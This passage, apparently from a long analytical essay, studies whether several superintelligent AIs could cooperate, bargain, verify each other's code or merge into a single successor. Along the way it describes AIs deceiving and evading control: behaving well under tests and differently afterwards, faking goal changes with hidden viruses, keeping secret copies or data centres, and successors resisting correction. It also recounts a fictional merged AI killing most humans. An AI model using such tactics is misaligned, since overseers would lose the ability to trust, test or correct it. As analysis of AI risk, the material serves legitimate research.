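| DupocBot | CupodBot | only A defects | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | CupodBot | both defect | 1, 1 |

To find out which programs would spread, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those that scored above average became more common. Every population they started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. In these populations, cooperators that could read their opponents outgrew the rest, but a different choice of programs might give a different result.

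### Simulation and groups of three

Large neural networks may be too opaque for anyone to prove what they will do. An AI could instead run the other AI's program and see what it does. But if each program simulates the other, every simulation must contain another one, and the process never ends.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. At ε = 0.05, two such programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates unconditionally. Each program further out copies that choice, so both end up cooperating. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2, whereas it would have got 3 by cooperating.

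With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which has to simulate two more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. A program could avoid this by simulating only one of the others at random, but then it may be unable to identify which player to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each of three players gets 6 if all cooperate. If player 2 defects, it gets 11 if the others do nothing, 8 if only player 1 punishes it, and 5 if player 3 stops cooperating as well. Both have to respond to make defection unprofitable. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

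Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which they all use to decide when to stop simulating. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Superintelligences should be able to find a shared source of randomness, such as radio noise from a distant star, so the need for one seems a minor obstacle for an alliance of three.

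### Sharing secrets on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the same idea to private information. In their model, each agent's program controls what the agent reveals as well as how it acts. The program reveals the agent's private information only to agents whose programs reveal theirs in return and will carry out the agreed deal. It punishes any agent whose program does not meet these conditions.

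This would solve the problem of the strong B with a flaw to hide. B's program could reveal its strength only if A's program would then offer half the flow and not exploit the flaw. Each would get 0.5, compared with 0.45 from a fight. A would lose nothing if B were weak, because A could still make the low offer.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents whose programs can both make binding promises and verify secrets can reach any outcome that wastes nothing, provided each agent does at least as well as it would under punishment. If the programs can make binding promises but cannot verify secrets, the agents can sustain only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, because neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough to achieve it.

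An AI that read its rival's code could learn secrets before any conditions for sharing them were met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other fully but could report only what their programs had agreed to reveal, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The AIs would not need a mediator, but they would have to trust the box. If one of them had built it, the other would have to check it as carefully as it would have checked its rival.

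### Is the code an AI shows the code it runs?

All of these results assume that each AI sees the program that will actually determine what the other does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program will do without changing what the other sees, being able to read programs makes no difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only result is then mutual defection.

They also tested partial transparency, where each program receives a signal that gives only probabilities about which opponent it faces. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated if they were at least 80 per cent sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, only mutual defection was an equilibrium. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends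 on the eight programs they used. But if real AIs have a similar threshold, a small loss of transparency, perhaps after one of them redesigns itself, could end cooperation that had looked secure.

A rival can fake its code, for example by showing an old version of itself or by giving access to a machine that runs the agreed program while a more powerful copy runs elsewhere. That copy might stay offline until a certain date, so finding no copy today would not rule one out. Tests cannot prove the code is genuine either, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs guard against a version of this by hiding how deep in a chain of simulations they are, because a program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality.

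How sure an AI needs to be that its rival's code is genuine depends on what happens if it is wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, an AI that cooperates gets 3 if the code is genuine and 0 if it is fake, while mutual defection gives 1. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of a fake is below two thirds. But an AI that disarms could lose everything to a rival with fake code. In the earlier disarmament example at δ = 0.99, it should disarm only if the chance of a fake is below 8 per cent.

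*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AIs might reach that level of confidence. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have compact, readable designs, but AIs that grow out of present methods may be as opaque as brains. When the survey appeared, researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm but still mostly didn't understand its nervous system. Superintelligences might rebuild themselves to be easier to read, but an AI could hide something in its surroundings before doing so.

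Another possibility in the survey is an arbitrator, a much more capable system that the AIs build together to judge whether each of them means what it promises. Because all of them would watch its construction, none could easily bias it. It would not be a singleton if it only reported its findings and the AIs kept their own power. But it would have to remain much more capable than the AIs as they improved, which would take a lot of resources, and a system that capable might become the greatest danger to all of them.

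An AI may find it easier to prove that it will keep a narrow promise than to prove how it will behave in general. The survey mentions automatic devices, such as the nuclear control systems the Soviet Union is thought to have built, which sensors alone could trigger. Outsiders can understand how a simple device works even if they can't understand its owner. For example, two AIs could each place vital hardware where the other could destroy it. Neither would need to read the other's code, but each would have to be sure that the other's hardware was vital and had no hidden replacement.

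### Changing goals to gain trust

An AI that cannot prove it will keep a promise could instead give itself a reason to keep it. In the earlier example of a shift in power, A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and B attacked because A would soon have gained by breaking its promise to share equally. If A could change its goals so that it saw taking more than half as a terrible outcome, B could safely wait. A would then get 50 instead of the 40 it expected from the war, so it would benefit from the change even by its old goals.

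Miller and colleagues argue that an AI will usually change its own goals only if it expects the change to serve its current goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goals. A could not just keep its old goals and behave as if they had changed, because B would see that A still stood to gain by breaking its promise later, and would attack.

The ability to change goals also makes reputation a weaker reason to keep promises. People often keep promises because others will not trust them again if they don't. An AI that broke its word could regain trust by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to lying, so it would lose less by cheating. Once AIs can make themselves provably honest, any that declines looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. If everyone knew the spell existed, refusing to cast it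 before a business negotiation would count against you.

An AI would gain even more by faking the change than by making it. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could hide a virus and then really change its goals, and the virus would later change them back. The changed AI would not want this to happen, so it would have its own reason to look for the virus, but its partners would still have to worry that it had missed something.

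But B would not need to be nearly certain in the power-shift example, because it could still fight if A deceived it. After the shift, B could keep between 16 and 36, depending on how much A demanded. Even if A would leave B with only 16, waiting is better than attacking if the chance of deception is below about 30 per cent. An AI can therefore trust a rival on much weaker evidence if it keeps its weapons than if it gives them up.

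Changing goals to build trust can backfire. In another example from Miller and colleagues, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AI agreed to both changes and now works against its original goal.

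An AI that changes its goals could protect itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be bad by its original goals. But a partner will trust it less if those original goals still influence what it does. Two AIs that adopted exactly the same goals would have little left to fight over, and might as well hand everything to a joint successor.

### When binding promises collide

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In a game from Miller and colleagues, two agents get $100 if they can agree how to split it, and nothing otherwise. If one agent visibly cannot bear to receive less than $80, it will probably get that much. If both agents are like this, they cannot agree on a split and get nothing.

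Suppose each of two equal AIs can lock itself into demanding 52 per cent of the flow, and each must decide before seeing the other's choice. If only one locks in, the other accepts 48 per cent. If both do, they fight, and each can expect 45 per cent on average.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| A locks in | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.45 |

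Each AI wants to lock in only if the other does not. In one equilibrium, each locks in with probability 0.4, so both lock in and fight 16 per cent of the time. If the demand is 54 per cent, each locks in with probability 0.8 and they fight 64 per cent of the time. These AIs sometimes fight even though they are equally strong, know it, and can bind themselves perfectly.

The AI that first commits to a demand, and proves it in time, gets the better deal. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has learned much about the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, warns that two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before either had verified what the other was doing. Each could make its demand conditional, backing down if the other had made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down invites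 high demands, so each might stick to an unconditional one.

Faster communication would help because it leaves two AIs less time to lock in incompatible demands without the other knowing. Parties that can exchange offers quickly also tend to get better deals than those who join the talks late or rarely, because they have more chances to object, make counter-offers and trade one issue against another. The European powers of the 1880s, for example, were bitter rivals, but they negotiated with one another constantly and settled rules for dividing Africa at a conference that no African state attended.

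This could matter even among AIs of equal strength. An alliance of three is in danger if any two members can bind themselves to each other first. Two AIs with similar designs might verify each other's promises much sooner than either could verify the third's.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

AIs that might fail to agree on a split may still be able to agree to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off and at least one better off, whatever strategies they would have used otherwise. The AIs can accept such a change without first agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

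*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and both do very badly if both dare. In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 never concedes, because swerving always gives it more points.

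Before playing, the two players agree that their choices of "dare" or "swerve" will only be tokens, and they bind themselves to actions and transfers of points that depend on those tokens. If player 1 chooses the "dare" token and player 2 chooses "swerve", player 2 actually swerves and player 1 gives it 3 of the 8 points. If both choose "dare", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that both actually dare, and otherwise both swerve.

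| Choices | Original points | Points with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every score in the new game is half the old score plus 2.5. This doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should make the same choices as before. Neither player ends up with less than in the old game, whatever those choices are.

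The improvement is possible because conceding produces 8 points in total, while the best of the other outcomes produces 6. The two AIs that might lock in demands of 52 per cent have no such unused option. Every peaceful split already uses the whole flow, so payments between them cannot produce a safe Pareto improvement. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can help.

The two AIs could sell a third party the right to a tenth of the flow in any case where both lock in. They would then hand over that tenth instead of destroying it in a fight, and each would keep 0.45, the same as the fight would have been worth to it. Their incentives stay the same, so both lock in 16 per cent of the time and the right is worth 0.016. If the outsider pays that much, the two AIs together expect as much as if they never fought. However, this does not remove the problem of verification, because everyone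 has to be able to rely on the contract.

A surrogate goal works in a similar way against threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could give his AI agent an extra goal, so that it cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

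Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this surrogate goal into agents based on language models, using 101 scenarios. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training was much better at making it respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats. So was splitting the task into separate steps that detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and had the model respond to that. This step-by-step method had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, so they show that the idea can work but are little evidence of how well superintelligences could use it.

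AIs could also agree to renegotiate after bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that act as they otherwise would, but look for an outcome that is better for everyone before a conflict begins. Under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. Two AIs that had each demanded 52 per cent would then get at least 48 per cent each, compared with 45 per cent from a fight.

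But if the AIs foresee this, they may demand more. An AI guaranteed 0.48 after a failed bargain loses nothing by locking in a demand for 0.52, so both would do it. If the remaining 0.04 were then wasted, each would get 0.48, less than the 0.492 it could expect on average when failure meant a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects AIs to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands, and it is still working out how they could ensure this.

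There may also be several safe Pareto improvements to choose from, each better for a different AI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various kinds of these improvements on 50,000 random games of each size. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common but generally made it harder to agree on one, because the players could also bargain over how to divide the gains.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it worries that an early decision could accidentally rule them out. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Developers might also forbid their AI to change its goals without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could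 no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

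## Merging into a single agent

Even when two AIs keep their promises to each other, each has to continue checking that the other is doing so. They could avoid this by merging into one new agent that combines their goals.

### Why merging might beat trading

Companies that want to work together face a similar choice. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows enough about the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but managers and staff partly pursue their own interests, so the merged company has to supervise them for as long as it exists.

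Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utilities and give it all their information and property. They would need to check only once, while building it, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

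In the earlier example of armed peace, merging, like disarming, is worth 4 more to each AI than fighting. Two disarmed AIs have to keep up inspections forever, so at δ = 0.999 each can devote at most 0.004 per period to them. If they merged instead, each could devote up to 4 to checking the successor, because it would do so only once.

Merging has less of an advantage over trade if AIs can easily read each other's code, since that would make trade easier too. Merging is most attractive when AIs can't easily inspect each other but can easily inspect a new AI as they build it.

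Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which suggests that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. It also points out a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If being able to merge makes AIs much more competitive, developers who keep control of their AI may put it at a disadvantage.

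### How a merger could work, and how an AI could cheat

The AIs would first agree on how much weight to give each goal. They would then build the successor in a place they could both watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and finally shut themselves down. Either AI could try to cheat at any stage.

When the AIs negotiate the weights, each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Critch (2017) warns in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties might also misreport their beliefs, or overstate how much the joint agent's decisions matter to them. An AI could also change its goals just before the talks. If its new goals made it refuse any share below 60 per cent, an inspection would confirm that it was telling the truth about them. To prevent this, the AIs could base the weights on the goals each had before it expected to merge, perhaps using records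 of its training, though an AI could forge those records.

During construction, either AI could hide a flaw in the successor's design, in its chips or in the tools for testing them. It needs only one flaw that the other AI fails to find. This is probably the most dangerous stage for cheating, because the later stages are safe only if the successor works as agreed.

The transfer is safer than it looks. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a race to superintelligence, an AI that broke the deal when the transfer was 30 per cent complete would have to fight all of its rival's forces and the 30 per cent of its own that the successor already ran.

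Suppose two equal AIs start with 50 units each, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total strength. The other figures are as before, with δ = 0.99. Completing the merger is worth 50 to each AI.

| Share transferred | Cheat's units against the rest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 50 | 46 |
| 30% | 35 against 65 | 31 |
| 60% | 20 against 80 | 16 |
| 90% | 5 against 95 | 1 |

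Cheating becomes less attractive as the AIs hand over more to the merged agent. It doesn't matter much who goes first, because the merged agent would still use whatever it had received to fight a cheat. Disarmament makes cheating more attractive as it goes on, because every weapon the AIs destroy makes a hidden one more dangerous.

An AI could still hold back secret data centres. *AI 2027* suggests this would be very risky, because the successor would hunt for them once it ran most of the hardware. Five hidden units would have little chance against 95 in an open fight. They would be a greater threat if a small force could win by surprise or do enough damage to extort a better deal.

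The AIs should shut down only after they have transferred everything else. An AI that then refused to shut down would have nothing to fight with. Hidden copies might survive, but they would need hardware to do any harm.

### Why the last two are a special case

Some minds may be unable to merge in this way but able to change their own goals. Dai suggests that a group of them could all adopt the same combined goal. This should work as well as a merger if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. While there are many groups, outsiders can do this. When only two groups are left, there are no outsiders, so Dai thinks the process may stop there.

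Stopping at two agents is risky because, in the majority model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a pair is stable only if both sides are exactly equal in power. At earlier stages, the AIs outside a merger might not be trustworthy supervisors either. For example, if AIs with powers of 3 and 4 merge, they outweigh an AI with a power of 5, which would then have good reason to sabotage the merger it was supposed to supervise.

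AIs that build a successor together don't need a third party, because each can watch the construction for itself. The last two AIs could therefore merge if each was good enough at detecting flaws in the successor.

The order in which AIs merge also affects how much weight each one's goal gets. If A and B merge equally, and the result then merges equally with C, C's goal gets half the weight and A's and B's get a quarter each, so an AI does better by joining last. If the weights instead depend on power, an AI does better by joining early, because A and B together could force C to accept less than a third of the weight.

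### What the successor would maximise

The AIs should want an efficient plan, meaning one that no other plan could improve on for one AI without making the other worse off. Economists call such a plan Pareto optimal. If the AIs have the same beliefs and can choose between plans at random, every efficient plan maximises

w_A × E[U_A] + w_B × E[U_B]

for some weights w_A and w_B that are not negative. E[U_A] is A's expected utility, the average of its utility over everything that might happen, and E[U_B] is the same for B.

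To see why, we can plot every plan as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Choosing at random between two plans can give any point on the straight line between them, depending on the probabilities, so the points form a shape with no dents. The efficient plans lie on its outer edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights.

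The best-known result of this kind is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that the group already has a utility function of its own. *A fungibility theorem* presents a version by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that does not need this assumption.

For example, suppose two AIs share 100 units of energy and 100 of metal. A gets 2 points from each unit of energy and 1 from each unit of metal, and B gets the reverse. If they split both resources equally, each gets 150 points. A successor that maximises the weighted sum of their points gives each resource to whichever AI's use of it adds more to that sum.

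| Weight on A's goal | Energy serves | Metal serves | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | B | B | 0, 300 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | A | B | 200, 200 |
| above 2/3 | A | A | 300, 0 |

With equal weights, each AI gains 50 points. They could gain as much by trading, but each would end up with only 180 points if they had to spend a tenth of their resources on arms.

The theorem does not determine the weights. As Critch notes, a plan that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient, though nobody would expect both to agree to it. The AIs have to bargain over what each should get and then find weights that produce that result.

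Sometimes no weights will do that reliably. Suppose A would win a fight seven times in ten, and a fight would destroy a tenth of both resources. A can expect 189 points from fighting and B can expect 81, so they might agree on 240 for A and 120 for B. A weight of 2/3 on A's goal allows this result, but the successor would then be indifferent among all ways of dividing the metal. B could end up with anything from 0 to 200 points, and if the weight were even slightly higher, B would get nothing.

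The AIs could solve this with a lottery. With probability 0.4, the successor would serve only A. Otherwise, it would give A the energy and B the metal. A then expects 240 points and B 120. Critch suggests instead altering the utility functions slightly so that the outer edge curves. Each extra unit would then add a little less than the one before, so the successor would have a definite reason to stop at the agreed split.

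In Powell's lottery between two armed states, the loser could go to war anyway. A merger removes that problem if the draw happens after the transfer, when the loser no longer has anything to fight with.

A lottery also answers an objection that Dai raised a few weeks after proposing mergers. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI gets 1 point if at least 60 per cent of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 point if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A successor that added up the points would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the two might agree only to a successor that was irrational by the usual standard, because it would have to prefer an even chance of either goal to certain success at one. But they could build a machine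 that tosses a coin once and then rationally pursues the goal the coin selects.

The scale of each utility function matters too, because doubling an AI's utility function has the same effect as doubling its weight. *Gains from trade*, also by Armstrong, proposes dividing each agent's utility by how much it would gain from controlling the other's decisions. If a galactic republic merges with a slug that owns one leaf, the slug would gain a galaxy and the republic only a leaf. The slug's utility is therefore divided by a much larger number, and the republic's goals dominate.

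In the comments, Dai pointed out that if Alice and Carol both value resources linearly and Alice owns slightly more, Alice gets everything. Another commenter added that Alice would then turn down a gift to both of them if it would leave Carol slightly ahead. Two nearly equal AIs would do better to agree on their shares first, then choose weights or a lottery that would produce those shares.

### When the AIs disagree about facts

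A merger can also be unattractive if it averages two AIs' different beliefs. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which either AI could instead spend on something worth 2 points to it. Each AI values the contents at 3 points and is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected 2.7 points is more than the 2 points from spending the $1 elsewhere. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance of being right, worth only 1.35 points, so it would try neither.

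Critch shows that an efficient joint agent would use A's beliefs to judge how well an action serves A's goal and B's beliefs to judge how well it serves B's, rather than averaging the two sets of beliefs. The safe is then no longer a problem, because the joint agent could try both guesses and give the contents to the AI that guessed correctly. Each AI expects 2.7 points from this, as before.

The weights must also change over time. At each step, the joint agent multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that party's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far. It therefore gives more weight to the goal of whichever party has predicted better.

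Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 20 points from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from an even split. The robot starts by giving Alice's and Bob's points equal weight. If it sees a red cake, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and the robot gives her the whole cake. A robot with fixed weights could not offer both of them an expected 27 points.

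Over many observations, the shift can become very large. Suppose A thinks a kind of event is 60 per cent likely, B thinks it is 50 per cent likely, and A is right. After 100 observations in which the event occurs 60 times, A's goal has about 7.5 times the weight of B's. After 500 observations in the same proportion, it has about 24,000 times the weight. In the example of energy and metal, B would lose even the metal once the ratio passed 2 to 1, after about 35 observations.

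Both AIs would agree to this beforehand, because each expects its own predictions to be better. But one of them would be wrong, and it could end up with almost nothing, as if it had lost a war.

Two superintelligences might disagree much less than this. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B merely knows something that A doesn't, A could offer B more weight in exchange for the information, and their beliefs would move closer together. They should probably settle as many factual disputes as they can before merging, because even a small disagreement can decide who gets everything if it lasts long enough.

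### Goals that are hard to combine

The mathematics assumes that each AI has a utility function that can be separated from the rest of it. Current AIs are neural networks, and *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) notes that whatever goals they learn are spread chaotically across billions of parameters. Nobody knows how to extract such a goal and average it with another.

A superintelligence might rebuild itself so that its goals were easier to find. Two AIs might also merge without explicit utility functions, by negotiating a description of what they both want and training a successor to follow it. Human groups have merged without fully specifying their interests. The marriage of Ferdinand and Isabella helped unite Spain partly because it only had to reconcile the interests of two royal houses, which were much simpler than those of everyone they ruled.

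If simple goals make merging easier, AIs may simplify their goals to join a winning coalition, and discard things they would have wanted to keep.

*AI 2027* describes a way to postpone the problem. Its fictional Agent-4 has conflicting drives and can't tell which are its real goals, so it builds a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Two AIs could similarly build an AI that protects them both while they work out what they want. They would then share an enforcer without yet having merged their goals.

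Another objection is that the successor may neglect one goal if the other turns out to be much easier to satisfy. Suppose each AI wants a different product, one unit of resources makes one unit of either, and a future discovery will double the output of one product, with each equally likely to benefit. If the AIs split one unit of resources evenly, each gets 0.5 or 1 units of its product, for an average of 0.75. A successor that weighted both goals equally would put everything into the product with doubled output, so each AI would get 2 units or nothing, for an average of 1.

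If both AIs value output linearly, they should therefore accept the risk of neglect in advance. If utility is instead the square root of output, the successor puts two thirds of the resources into the product that takes fewer resources to make and the rest into the other. The neglect is a problem only if one AI already suspects which product will come to take fewer resources, because it could then propose equal weights without revealing its suspicion.

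### Can the successor be trusted?

Salib argues that an AI would find it about as hard to align a more capable AI with its own goals as humans do. Training often produces goals that differ from the intended ones. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. An AI that learned to value bending metal into paperclips might likewise train a successor that preferred casting them.

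In a merger, the successor has to get both AIs' goals and the weights between them right. If a failed successor is worth nothing to either AI, merging beats fighting only if the chance of failure is below 8 per cent at δ = 0.99, or below 0.8 per cent at δ = 0.999. These are the same limits as for secret rearmament in the disarmament example. Testing the successor with a few resources first would help, but a badly aligned one might behave well until it controlled enough resources to resist correction.

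Superintelligences would probably be better at aligning a successor than Salib's argument suggests. Salib is mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability that use present training methods, and accepts that an AI which had solved alignment could improve itself safely. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working on alignment at 60 times human speed. The successor also doesn't have to be more capable than the AIs that build it, at least at first, so they might understand it as well as they understand themselves.

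Merging is harder for an AI whose goals refer to itself. Salib expects many AIs to have such goals, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. An AI that wants to maximise the metal it bends itself gains nothing from metal that a successor bends after it has shut down. For the same reason, two AIs with identical goals of this kind could still be rivals. An AI like this might accept a guardian that kept it running, but not a full merger.

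### The joint AI in *AI 2027*

In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence that secretly pursues its own goals. Both countries build huge arsenals on their AIs' advice. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace the AIs with Consensus-1, a joint successor that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and the United States publicly replaces all the chips that run its old model.

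The deal is a real compromise between the AIs' goals. People in the story mistake this merger for a peace treaty between countries, partly because the same inspections serve both. Consensus-1 has no rival, and it kills nearly all humans in 2030, once it is almost certain to succeed.

The scenario is weaker evidence that equally powerful AIs would merge. The American AI is far ahead of the Chinese one in early 2028, and by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reasoning it might have attacked instead of making a deal. The scenario's only explanation for the deal is that the two AIs did not want to fight. By the end, Earth matches the American AI's idea of utopia, which suggests the terms were far from equal.

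*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario from 2026, has a different kind of Consensus-1. Three AIs agree to divide space, with 50 per cent for one and 25 per cent for each of the others, and build Consensus-1 to enforce the split. The original AIs survive and pursue their own goals, so this is not a merger by the definitions used here, though it is a singleton if they can no longer resist Consensus-1.

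In this version, the AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing except Consensus-1. For the first few months, the world shuts down about 90 per cent of its AI hardware and tries to keep undeclared hardware below 5 per cent. Even when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the AIs are not entirely confident that it has the right goals. The writers chose to have Consensus-1 succeed, but the long and fragile transition seems realistic.

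### The most lasting cooperation, or the end of it

A merger passes the three tests for lasting cooperation almost automatically. No member can leave, no common enemy is holding the members together, and power cannot shift between them. The agreed terms may also last longer than a treaty's. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of the members' goals has a reason to protect the weights, because any change would make things worse by its current goals.

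Merging would also free up the resources that separate AIs would use to keep each other's trust. Miller and colleagues imagine coalitions of superintelligences in which each member, as it gets smarter, also gets better at finding ways to betray its partners. Each therefore uses much of its new resources to change its goals so that it seems trustworthy, whether or not it is.

But the AIs cooperate only until the merger is complete. After that, a single agent carries out the plan, and if the original AIs weighted their goals wrongly or misunderstood them, neither is left to renegotiate. Two AIs that stay separate can correct such mistakes, and each can still defend what it has.

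Merging therefore makes most sense when the AIs would otherwise spend heavily on arms. Two equal AIs that each spend a tenth of their income on arms have a lot to gain from merging. If they each spend only 2.5 per cent, about the share of economic output that countries spend on their militaries, then at δ = 0.99 armed peace is worth 48.75 to each AI and a merger is worth 50. In that case, they would do better to stay separate if the successor had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of failing completely.

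## Whether many superintelligences could coexist for the very long term

An AI that has good reason to stay separate this year will face the same choice every year after that. Coexistence lasts only if no complete conquest or merger ever happens. *Paths to singleton* treats either outcome as irreversible, because a singleton would have both the motive and the means to stop any comparable rival from arising. If that is right, even a tiny yearly risk of conquest or merger matters over a long enough time.

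### How small risks add up

Suppose the coexistence of many superintelligences has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, whether by conquest or merger. The chance that it survives n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. The annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million for coexistence to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

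No constant risk, however small, would let plurality last forever. If the risks in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

As long as no single year's risk is 100 per cent, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Even a risk that keeps falling towards zero can make the sum infinite if it falls too slowly.

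| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| falls in proportion to 1/(100 + years elapsed) | 79% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Nobody knows the yearly risk that plurality would end, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent, it averages 0.1 per cent. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent would give plurality a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but under this uncertainty the chance is 57 per cent. If plurality did last that long, the probability that the risk was zero would rise from 50 to 88 per cent. A long peace is therefore some evidence that the peace will continue, unless an event such as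 the completion of a new weapon is about to change the risk.

A singleton might also break up. Its copies around distant stars could come to want different things, or it could make a mistake when redesigning itself. If each year a singleton had a 0.01 per cent chance of splitting and a plurality had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending, the world would be plural about 9 per cent of the time in the long run. A singleton's breakup would not bring back any AI it had destroyed.

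Several things could make the yearly risk fall. If there are only so many useful weapons to invent, the AIs will eventually invent them all, and then no new weapon can upset the balance of power. The AIs may also get better at monitoring one another, or spread out until none can reach all the others. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will permanently separate groups of galaxies. If different AIs hold different groups by then, the risk that one will conquer all the others falls to zero.

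Other risks have no obvious reason to fall. An AI may misjudge a rival, accidentally change its own goals when it redesigns itself, or build a successor it cannot control.

How much the AIs would spend on reducing the risk depends on what they stand to lose. If a fight between two equal AIs would destroy 10 per cent of the flow, an AI that values resources linearly would give up at most 10 per cent of its income to prevent one. An AI whose utility is the square root of its share would value a fight the same as a guaranteed 22.5 per cent of the flow, so it would give up as much as 55 per cent of its income. Plurality is therefore more likely to last among AIs that are reluctant to risk what they have.

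### Growth and economies of scale

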